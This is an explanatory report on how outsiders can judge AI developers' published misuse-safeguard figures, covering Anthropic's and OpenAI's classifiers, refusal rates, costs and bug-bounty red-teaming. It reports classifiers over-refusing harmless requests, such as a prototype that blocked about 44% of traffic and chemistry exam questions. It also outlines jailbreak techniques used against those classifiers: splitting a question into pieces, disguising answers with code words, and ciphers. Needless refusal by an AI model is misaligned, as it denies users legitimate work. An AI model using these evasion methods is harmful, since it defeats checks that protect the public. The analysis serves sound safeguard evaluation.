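# Outside assessment of the misuse-safeguard figures AI developers publish

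## What do developers claim for their misuse safeguards, and when does a figure test the claim?

Misuse safeguards are measures AI developers take to stop people from getting seriously harmful help from a model, such as help building a biological weapon or attacking a computer system. They include training the model to refuse, automated filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use the model, monitoring of past conversations, and account bans. A developer that releases a powerful model often publishes a safeguard claim, which is an argument that its safeguards keep a named kind of misuse acceptably unlikely.

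Outsiders cannot inspect a company's traffic, so they must judge the claim largely from what the company chooses to publish, including a few figures from the deployed system. In *Second Key Update*, an instalment of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) concluded that the overall effectiveness of current safeguards remained uncertain because there were too few shared metrics and evaluation methods.

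### How the layers work together

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, sorts misuse safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards keep users who have access to a model from getting harmful help from it. Access safeguards keep dangerous users from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective over time. The scheme does not cover protection against model theft, although a thief could run a stolen copy without any safeguards.

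If a user asks a chatbot for help making a pathogen more dangerous, the first obstacle is the model's training. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public account of the model's tests and safeguards, that it trained the reasoning version of GPT-5 to refuse all requests for help with weaponisation. It also trained the model never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics, meaning biology that can serve medicine or an attack, though the model may still answer in general terms.

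Classifiers are smaller automated systems around the model that read requests or answers and block or flag those they classify as harmful. OpenAI uses two in sequence. A fast one checks whether a passage concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines which category of biological threat, if any, the answer falls into, and therefore whether the user may see it. The two classifiers check user messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers used by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic's staff sorted uses of the model into prohibited, borderline and clearly permissible, generated artificial examples of each, and trained language models on them to block the harmful ones. At launch these classifiers covered only biological weapons.

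Developers also run slower checks after the conversation. Offline monitors can be more accurate than live classifiers because no user is waiting for them, but they cannot stop an answer that has already gone out. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to find accounts that seek help with biological threats. It bans these accounts and, in extreme cases, may notify the police. Both companies also have programmes to give vetted biosecurity laboratories a version with fewer restrictions, though OpenAI was still building its own.

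Engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on hard prompts from red-teamers (people a developer engages to attack its own system) with doctorates relevant to biosafety. Training alone produced an acceptable answer 92.1% of the time. On a separate set of difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. About 1.3% of such requests would get past both layers (0.079 × 0.162) if the layers failed independently and the two test sets were alike, but there is little reason to assume either. OpenAI built the monitor's test set partly from examples that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and an attacker looks for wording that defeats both layers at once. The British institute found several jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, that beat GPT-5's training but that the monitor then flagged. It found another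 that got past every layer, which OpenAI was patching when the system card came out. OpenAI added that anyone developing that jailbreak in practice would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account.

### The shift of 2025

Until the spring of 2025, developers relied much less on safeguards to argue that their models were safe. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, distinguishes between showing that a system lacks dangerous capabilities and showing that it is safe despite having them. Developers had relied on the first. Then, within about three months, four of them said that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards contained the risk. Anthropic said this in May about Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI said it in July about ChatGPT agent and in August about GPT-5. Google DeepMind and xAI also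 said it in August, about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4, which xAI had released a month before.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, uses the term "inability case" for the argument based on tests that the model fails, and "control case" for the argument based on measures against misuse by people who would otherwise get real help from the model.

The companies did not claim to know that the danger was real. Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, which it called AI Safety Level 3. All its earlier models had used baseline protections that included refusal training. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, likewise said that the company lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could guide a novice to severe biological harm but had turned on the safeguards anyway (Fortune, 2025).

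If the model could not have helped a novice anyway, there would be no attack even if the safeguards were useless. The absence of a known attack is therefore poor evidence that the safeguards work, so evidence has to come from how the safeguards themselves perform.

### What a safeguard claim requires

OpenAI made three claims for GPT-5, in nearly the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. On robustness, it said that users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model". On enforcement, it said it would detect any harmful help that got through and respond before severe harm resulted. On access control, it said it had taken security measures against theft of a version of the model that does not refuse.

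Anthropic promised less. Its policy at the time required the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic took this to mean that it must identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It set no numerical target for robustness because, it said, nobody can yet quantify the underlying risk from real-world statistics. The two companies' claims are worded very differently, but either one holds only if five things are true.

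The safeguards must cover every route to the model. People reach it through the developer's website, other firms' products that call it over a programming interface (API), and partners' cloud services. OpenAI stated that its classifiers covered all traffic to the GPT-5 versions it treated as dangerous. It also admitted that on the API it can be hard to tell whether a client firm is seeking harmful material or one of the firm's customers is doing so without the firm's knowledge. Anthropic's list of routes includes stealing a trusted customer's credentials and stealing the model itself. Anthropic added in a footnote that the classifiers could go down for a while and let harmful answers through. It expected this to be rare and considered it somewhat worse than a period with a working public jailbreak.

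The safeguards must catch most harmful requests along the routes they cover. The developer's threat model defines which requests count as harmful, and it is deliberately narrow. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin, because the experts it consulted thought most of the danger lay in long processes where a novice needs repeated help.

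Getting past the safeguards must also take an attacker much time and skill. Both companies expect a serious attempt to take weeks or months, and Anthropic expects it to take dozens of queries, so one harmful answer that slips through would not be enough. They mainly fear a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a class of harmful requests. This reasoning depends on the threat model being right. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker against threats where a little guidance is enough, such as when someone extracts a plan in one sitting and carries it out alone.

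The developer also has to notice failures and fix them before anyone can exploit them for long. Anthropic tested the fixing on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It split them by date, had a language model generate variations on the older half, and retrained a classifier on the result. The success rate of attacks in the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took under an hour and evaluating it took one or two more, though deploying it could take days. It is harder to test whether a developer will notice failures. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from the British institute between May and August 2025 and made fixes in response, but those came from testers whose job was to report gaps that a criminal would keep quiet about.

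Finally, the safeguards must stay usable enough that the developer keeps them on. Classifiers use computing power and block some legitimate work. Anthropic's retrained classifier succeeded against attacks, but it wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced biology questions, up from 17.9% before retraining. A developer whose filters block too many students and vaccine researchers will come under pressure to loosen them.

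A strong result on one of these conditions cannot make up for failure on another. For example, a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests on the developer's website does not protect a partner's service that runs without it.

### Four outcomes for a request

Most of the published figures are easier to understand with a table that sorts every request by whether it is harmful and whether the safeguards block it.

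| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | caught misuse | missed misuse (false negative) |
| **Harmless request** | false refusal (false positive) | ordinary use |

Kaj Sotala, commenting on Stein-Perlman's essay, described what looks like a false refusal. He had asked Claude how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, and the answer stopped mid-sentence. He guessed that the genetically engineered characters in his setting had triggered the biology filter.

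Two rates come from the row of harmful requests. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards catch. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful. Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful. OpenAI tuned its monitor for a high detection rate, accepting lower precision, and said that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

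When harmful requests are very rare, most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its safeguards wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones. The columns below compare the results under good and poor detection.

| | Detection rate 84% | Detection rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 84 | 20 |
| Harmful requests missed | 16 | 80 |
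| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| All blocked requests | 10,083 | 10,019 |
| Share of traffic blocked | 1.008% | 1.002% |

Five times as much misuse gets through in the second case, but the share of traffic blocked barely changes. Precision is below 1% in both cases. OpenAI's monitor had a precision of 64.7% on its test set, but that set contained a far larger proportion of dangerous material than ordinary traffic would, so the figure does not apply to live use.

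Missed misuse is also the hardest outcome to measure from live traffic, because the safeguards classified those requests as harmless. A developer can estimate it by running a more powerful monitor over stored conversations, and Anthropic gave this as one purpose of its offline monitoring. The estimate is limited by that monitor's accuracy, and it excludes conversations that the company does not retain.

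The table also simplifies, because harmfulness often depends on who is asking, and a general answer to a dual-use question is neither clearly a block nor clearly a pass. Anyone who counts outcomes has to decide how to classify such cases.

### Safety cases and indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear engineering have long relied on safety cases. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case needs objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which the arguments hold. The person writing the case breaks a broad claim into pieces small enough to test, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does for a hypothetical model.

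Developers write the argument before release, and conditions change afterwards. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses it with safety performance indicators. Each is a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, stress that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but may still be false if it doesn't, because an indicator does not catch every way in which a claim can fail.

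The standard also distinguishes lagging indicators, which record harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand. Lagging indicators alone do not meet the standard. That rule seems hard to dispute for biological weapons, because the lagging indicator would be an attack.

Anthropic's policy similarly required the company to specify in advance what empirical evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. In the public version of its safeguards report, Anthropic listed what it would monitor, including the public availability of universal jailbreaks, leaked credentials and the number of active participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting ways past the safeguards. The list has no thresholds, though the company has a fuller version that it does not publish.

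Elsewhere in the report, however, Anthropic states one numerical expectation, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. This is close to an indicator. It combines how often such jailbreaks appear with how long each one keeps working. If every fix took three days, one new public jailbreak every fifteen days would reach the upper limit of one day in five. Someone who kept a dated log of these jailbreaks and their fixes could check whether Anthropic was right.

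### When a figure tests a claim

A figure tests a safeguard claim only if it would have come out differently had the claim been false. Probability theory puts the same thing as a ratio:

odds on the claim after seeing the figure = odds before × (probability of the figure if the claim is true ÷ probability of the figure if it is false)

When the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is one, and the figure gives the reader no reason to be more or less confident in the claim. The share of traffic blocked in the invented service is close to that case, because it is about 1% whether detection is good or bad.

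The reader must also know what the figure counts, out of what total, over which period, and on which version of the system. Anthropic's pre-release tests show why the first two matter. It reported blocking 64.6% of one public set of hazardous-knowledge questions, 72.3% of another and 100% of the queries from its own trial of planning an attack. It counted a case as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question or the model's sampled answer. The public sets leave out the questions most relevant to the threat model because publishing them would be dangerous, so the lower percentages are less alarming than they look. The 100% figure tests the claim more directly, but the public report does not give the number of queries in the trial.

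The period a figure covers matters because attackers learn. Anthropic pointed out that few systems had classifiers of this kind when it ran its tests and that jailbreakers would probably adapt, so a low breach rate in the month after launch may not last.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited results from earlier versions of their systems. The red-teaming that Anthropic cited at greatest length used earlier classifiers, trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The classifiers it deployed were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the results implied. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused the monitor from ChatGPT agent and reprinted the earlier results instead of testing it again. Those results are informative about GPT-5 only if its answers are about as easy to judge as ChatGPT agent's.

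Developers publish four kinds of figure that outsiders might put to this test: how often the safeguards refuse harmless requests, what the classifiers cost to run, what bug bounties and red-teamers have found, and how many accounts the company has banned or reported. Refusal rates and running costs are most directly relevant to whether the safeguards are usable enough to stay on. Bounty and red-team results are relevant to how much effort an attacker needs, and the numbers of bans and reports to whether the developer notices misuse. None of the four is a detection rate on live traffic, so they are at best indirect evidence of how much misuse the safeguards miss.

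## What do published false-refusal rates and classifier costs measure?

Anthropic researchers have published refusal figures and running costs for two classifier systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that their system raised refusals on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05%. Their paper gives the newer system's cost as 3.5%, while Anthropic's announcement gives it as roughly 1%.

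False-refusal rates and classifier costs measure the burden that classifiers place on users and on the company. How much readers can learn about misuse from these figures depends on how the classifiers work and what the researchers counted.

### How the classifiers of 2025 worked

The "constitution" in the name is a list of plain-language rules that sorts content into harmful and harmless. For the version behind the 0.38% figure, the harmful list covered obtaining, making, stabilising and dispersing the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly. The harmless list included common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and metallurgy. It also included requests that are harmful in other ways, such as how to build a bomb or write ransomware, because the researchers built this system only for chemical weapons.

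They gave the rules to a version of Claude trained to help with anything, which wrote requests in each category and then answered them. After removing accidental refusals, they created more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and disguising them with known jailbreak techniques. They also added harmless material from contractors.

They used this data to train two classifiers, both based on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or part of one) of the answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops.

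Developers choose the thresholds, and lower ones block more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as chemistry homework. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks in their own collection while staying within limits on false refusals. They allowed the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The limit was 5% for WildChat's single-message conversations and for a benchmark of requests that models tend to refuse needlessly.

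The refusal rate is therefore partly a design choice. The researchers could have lowered it by raising the thresholds and missing more attacks, and a reader who sees only the refusal rate cannot tell how many attacks were missed.

Sharma and colleagues report two other refusal rates from live traffic. An early prototype, which withstood over 3,000 hours of red-teaming in a bounty programme, refused about 44% of requests on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Improved classifiers trained on the prototype's rules, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, refused about 1.74%. The system behind the 0.38% figure used the same improved method with the narrower chemical rules, so the difference between 1.74% and 0.38% probably comes mostly from the range of topics.

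The 44% figure also shows that a refusal rate can test a developer's claim that its safeguards are usable enough to leave on. That claim would have failed with the prototype but was plausible with the later system.

### What the researchers counted

To measure the effect on users, Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai's free and paid users and compared refusals with and without the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the work, added that the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the classifiers caused all 19 refusals and nothing else varied, the 95% confidence interval for the increase would run from about 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points.

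An average over all traffic also understates how often people who ask about chemistry are blocked, since most chatbot users never do. The researchers ran the same classifiers on chemistry questions from two academic benchmarks. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. In a set of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, roughly nine times the increase on general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the researchers expected the problem to shrink as models improved.

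The cost figure is an estimate from list prices. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers from live traffic and found that the average prompt had about 19,323 tokens and the average answer about 607. They then priced the work at the rates Anthropic charges customers of its API:

overhead = price of the classifiers reading the prompt and the answer ÷ price of the model reading the prompt and writing the answer

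Prompts made up 97% of the tokens, so the result depends mainly on the price of input tokens for a small model relative to a large one. If Anthropic had cut Haiku's price, the estimated overhead would have fallen with no change in the computation. The estimate also assumes an efficient set-up that keeps the classifiers' standing instructions in memory instead of reprocessing them. It is a reasonable guide to whether a company could afford the classifiers, but it does not measure the computing power used.

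### How the newer system works

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Some attackers split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, for instance as functions in a computer program, and told the model to reassemble it. Others told the model to disguise its answer by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that isn't given the request is unlikely to recognise such an answer.

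Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the question. It uses about 50% more compute than the older system because it reads answers with a Haiku-sized model instead of a smaller one.

They then offset the added computation with a cascade. A classifier about a third of the size of the main one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the main classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the first classifier can be small and flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

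In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe. As a model generates a token, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

score at a token = (weights × activations at that token) + constant

A probe uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. For example, the researchers calculated that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters.

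Each example used to train the probe carries a single label for the whole exchange. If an answer turns dangerous only in its fifth paragraph, ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring the four harmless paragraphs before it as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concentrated the penalty on the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not cause an exchange to be flagged.

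If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination worked better in tests than either part alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

### Why the cost is both 3.5% and 1%

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each answer with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

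| Design | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 100.0 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks, from the top row to the bottom, so the differences among the last three could easily be due to chance.

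The paper reports "relative compute overhead" in per cent, which is easy to misread. The 3.5% is a share of the compute the older classifiers used. The roughly 1% in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post announcing the new system, is a share of the compute the model uses. If the older classifiers added 23.7% to the model's compute, 3.5% of that is 0.83%, which is close to the announced figure.

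This calculation is only a rough check, because the 23.7% came from an earlier pair of classifiers guarding a different model. Anthropic's 1% is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the researchers measured refusals on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet models are cheaper to run than Opus models, so the same classifiers would probably make up a larger share of the running cost on Sonnet.

The cost of any two-stage design follows a simple formula:

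cost per request = cheap screen + (share escalated × expensive check)

If running the cascade's main classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the screen takes about a third of a unit. The screen escalates about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43. The screen accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Replacing the screen with a probe that needs almost no compute therefore made a large difference, whereas a more efficient main classifier would have saved little.

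With the probe, the first term almost vanishes and only the escalated share matters, which was about 5.5% on live traffic. In the cascade, the main classifier accounted for 23% of the total cost of 27.8, or 6.4, for checking 10% of traffic. Checking all traffic would therefore cost 64, and 5.5% of that is 3.5. This matches the published figure more closely than such rounded inputs would lead one to expect. The researchers also say that the updated main classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's cost threefold, which would put the cost of checking all traffic at 50 and the final system's cost at 2.75.

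What users ask about can also affect how much compute the classifiers use. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts, with OpenAI's, which checks whether the content concerns biology. A first stage that screens by topic sends more content to the next stage when more people discuss that topic, so if more students were revising for biology exams, compute use would rise even if misuse stayed the same.

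Outside assessors can use overhead figures to test whether a developer can afford to run a safeguard on all its traffic. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the older system's costs and refusals had limited its viability. An overhead of 1% is a weak excuse for leaving a route to the model unguarded, but the figure does not establish that every route is guarded.

Overhead also doesn't measure whether the safeguard catches anything. A broken probe that never escalated an exchange would have the lowest overhead. More realistically, a developer can reduce overhead by raising the threshold for escalation, but the main classifier then never checks the attacks that fall below it. A cascade can catch at most the share of attacks that its first stage escalates. For the two-stage cascade, the researchers guarded against this by setting the first threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal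 red-teaming examples, but a new kind of attack might look quite different.

### Why the older system has two refusal rates

Anthropic describes the newer system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's, which it puts at 0.38%. But in the comparison of four designs, the original system refuses 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about 32%. The newer system also refuses slightly more queries than the exchange classifier or the cascade did.

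The two rates come from different systems. The two classifiers behind the 0.38% figure both used Claude 3.5 Haiku and covered only chemical weapons. For the later comparison, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a smaller model as the output classifier and placed the system in front of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

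The limit on refusals was also stricter for the rebuilt system, which had a target of 0.1% on WildChat, while the classifiers in the first paper could refuse up to 5% of single-message WildChat conversations. The stricter limit is probably the main reason for the lower rate, since broader rules would have raised it, but neither paper isolates the cause.

The two papers also used different units. The first reported the increase in refused conversations over the model's own refusals, while the second reported the share of queries that the classifiers refused. A long conversation contains many queries, so a single block raises a per-conversation rate more than a per-query rate.

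The 87% figure therefore mixes the effect of a better design with the effects of a different threshold, topic and unit. Some of these differences make the newer system's improvement look smaller. If Anthropic had started from the 1.74% refusal rate of its improved 2025 classifiers under the broader rules, the drop would have looked even larger. The rebuilt system is a better baseline because it has the same topic and WildChat target as the exchange classifier.

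The final system's 0.05% is the share of queries it would have refused in a shadow deployment, in which a new system scores live requests but its verdicts do not affect users. The researchers ran the shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. According to a caption in the paper's appendix, the production refusal rates come from the first week after deployment, so it is unclear whether the four rates cover comparable periods.

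### How refusals on all traffic became refusals of harmless queries

In the first paper, the 0.38% is an increase in refusals on production traffic, meaning everything users sent. Anthropic's February 2025 announcement already described it differently, saying that the classifiers had not substantially increased "the over-refusal rate on harmless user queries".

The second paper kept the phrase "production traffic" but dropped the word "increase", so it presented the 0.38% as a refusal rate. The difference matters to users because the model also refuses some requests itself. In the chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers accounted for only about half of all refusals. When Anthropic announced the newer system, it again described the 0.38% as an increase in refusals, but on "harmless queries" instead of production traffic, and it described the new 0.05% in the same way.

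United Nations University's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’*, an explainer on the second paper, goes further and calls the 0.38% a false positive rate, or roughly one in 260 legitimate queries. It also lists a 40-fold cut in computing cost in a comparison with previous Constitutional Classifiers, but that figure is relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs. Compared with the older system, the cut is about 29-fold.

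To call a refusal false, someone has to establish that the request was harmless. Neither paper describes anyone checking this for the refused production traffic. Sharma and colleagues call their sample of 5,000 conversations an over-refusal dataset, but they chose the conversations at random. They describe the WildChat chemistry conversations as benign, but the selection procedure in their appendix uses Claude only to judge whether each one is about chemistry. The exam questions are the most clearly harmless, because they come from published academic tests.

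The assumption behind the wording is still sensible, since most blocked requests are probably harmless when misuse is rare. The total share of traffic flagged also sets an upper limit on false alarms, so they made up at most 0.05% of traffic in the shadow deployment.

But treating every flagged query as harmless implies that the system caught no misuse that month. If some of the flagged queries were harmful, the classifiers did catch misuse and the false-refusal rate was lower than 0.05%. Someone would have to read the flagged queries to find out.

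Readers would also need to know what counts as a false refusal. The 2025 input classifier had instructions to flag every attempt to teach the model a cipher or an invented language, whatever the hidden content, because attackers use codes to evade the output classifier. A puzzle fan who asks Claude to converse in a homemade cipher is making a harmless request, but blocking it follows the rules. Conversely, a request about ransomware counts as harmless under the chemical rules even if it is harmful, so blocking it would be an error by the classifier's own standard.

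The refusal count also depends on what happens to flagged requests. A developer that sends them to a weaker model, as Anthropic later did with Claude Fable 5, can report fewer refusals without flagging fewer requests.

### A fall in detection that the refusal rate hardly registers

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of the harmless ones. The table compares three levels of detection, including one where the classifiers catch none of the harmful requests.

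| | Detection 95% | Detection 50% | Detection 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| All blocked requests | 50,095 | 50,050 | 50,000 |
| Share of traffic blocked | 0.05010% | 0.05005% | 0.05000% |

When detection falls from 95% to 50%, ten times as much misuse gets through, while the number of blocked requests drops by 45. Anthropic reports its rate to two decimal places, and at that precision all three systems have a refusal rate of 0.05%.

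Reporting more decimal places would not help much. If each harmless request has a small, independent chance of triggering the classifiers, a count of 50,000 blocked requests will vary by about 224 (its square root) from one period to the next by chance alone, and a drop of 45 is only a fifth of that. Real traffic varies far more, because users' interests change with the news and the school year.

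Bayes' rule in odds form gives the same result. Suppose a reader knows the false-refusal rate exactly, is unsure whether the detection rate is 95% or 50%, and sees 50,095 blocked requests. That count is only about 1.02 times as probable if detection is 95% as it is if detection is 50%. A reader who had thought the two rates equally likely would raise the probability of 95% detection from 50% to about 50.5%.

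Reading the blocked requests would be more informative. A reviewer would find about one harmful request in every 530 if the classifiers caught 95% of harmful requests, and about one in 1,000 if they caught 50%. But a fall from 95 to 50 caught requests could mean either that the classifiers had got worse or that fewer people had tried.

A refusal rate is more useful when published with a detection rate measured at the same thresholds. Without the detection rate, a developer could reduce refusals by loosening the classifiers and present the result as progress.

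### Detection rates from test sets

Anthropic's first paper measured detection on about 10,000 jailbreak prompts that the company had generated itself. The prompts concerned chemical weapons, and some were designed to get past classifiers. Anthropic reports that 86% succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers.

The output classifier stops an answer partway, so the user may already have seen something dangerous. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. The visible part was harmful in 117 of about 10,000 cases. They had generated the attacks by combining known techniques, some of which they had kept out of the training data, so the results are better evidence about variations on familiar attacks than about new kinds of attack.

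The 83.8% detection rate OpenAI reported for the second stage of its biology monitor also comes from a test set. The same measurement appears in the system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and outsiders cannot infer from it what fraction of dangerous requests from real users the monitor caught in either product.

The figure could be higher in live use, because a careless user would probably be easier to catch than the difficult test examples, or lower, because a skilled attacker can try many wordings. The test figure also leaves out the first stage, a topical classifier, and the second stage checks only what that classifier flags. If the classifier flagged 95% of dangerous biology, the two stages together would catch about 80%.

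OpenAI gives the monitor's precision on the same set as 64.7%, but a reader can't work out a false-refusal rate from this without knowing what share of the set was dangerous. Suppose the set contained 1,000 examples. If half were dangerous, the monitor caught 419 of them and wrongly flagged about 229 of the 500 harmless ones, or 46%. If only a tenth were dangerous, it wrongly flagged about 46 of 900, or 5%. Both cases fit the two published figures. To apply the result to live use, the reader must also know how closely the set's harmless examples resemble what people normally ask.

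Results from a biology test are weak evidence of how well a safeguard detects other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for what it calls High capability in cybersecurity. An attacker and a company's own security tester may need the same code, so detecting computer attacks is a different problem from detecting requests for help with pathogens. The detection rate of a cybersecurity monitor therefore has to be measured on cybersecurity requests.

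## What can bug bounty and red-team results show?

A test set can contain only attacks that the developer already knows about or can generate. To find new ones, developers run bug bounties or work with red-teamers directly. Anthropic has published detailed results from several of these programmes. OpenAI's bounty announcements give rules and prizes but no results. The British AI Security Institute has published some timings and general findings.

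### What Anthropic's testers found

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants to attack their prototype classifiers through the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. Over two months, participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers described the system's architecture to participants and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the attack got the model to answer. They estimate that 183 participants were active, meaning each sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

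To judge the answers, the researchers put the same questions to a model without safeguards and turned its answers into checklists of key points. A language model then scored each participant's answers against the checklists. An answer passed if it scored at least half the average score of the model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

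The researchers estimated the figure of over 3,000 hours from usage logs. They counted the blocks of time in which each participant used the system and calibrated the totals with the hours participants reported in surveys. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is the cautious end of the range. They warn that the self-reports may still have inflated the estimate.

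In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system protected by chemical-weapons classifiers for a week. It set eight questions, and the 339 people who passed at least one together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

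Cunningham and colleagues later used much the same method, again with eight questions, to test the four designs they were comparing. The top prize was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

| Design | Red-team queries | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Older system, rebuilt | 695,000 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 0 (by a stricter standard) |
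| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 0 |

For the two-stage cascade, the researchers report only that no attack drew answers to every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. For the other designs, half that detail was enough for an attack to count. The researchers add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade with substantial effort, so the bounty's count of zero did not mean that none existed.

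Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The most successful attack answered more than five, but not all, of the eight questions, and the tester who found it needed 30 hours.

### The tested system and the usable one

The prototype that withstood the 3,000-hour bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but Sharma and colleagues tested it only with automatically generated attacks. Their abstract reports both the bounty result and the 0.38-point increase, and a reader could easily assume they describe the same system.

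A classifier that blocks almost half of all requests is much harder to get past than one that people could use every day. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with a strict limit on refusals, participants found four universal jailbreaks, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. The rebuilt system also differed from the prototype in other ways, so the limit on refusals may not fully explain the jailbreaks.

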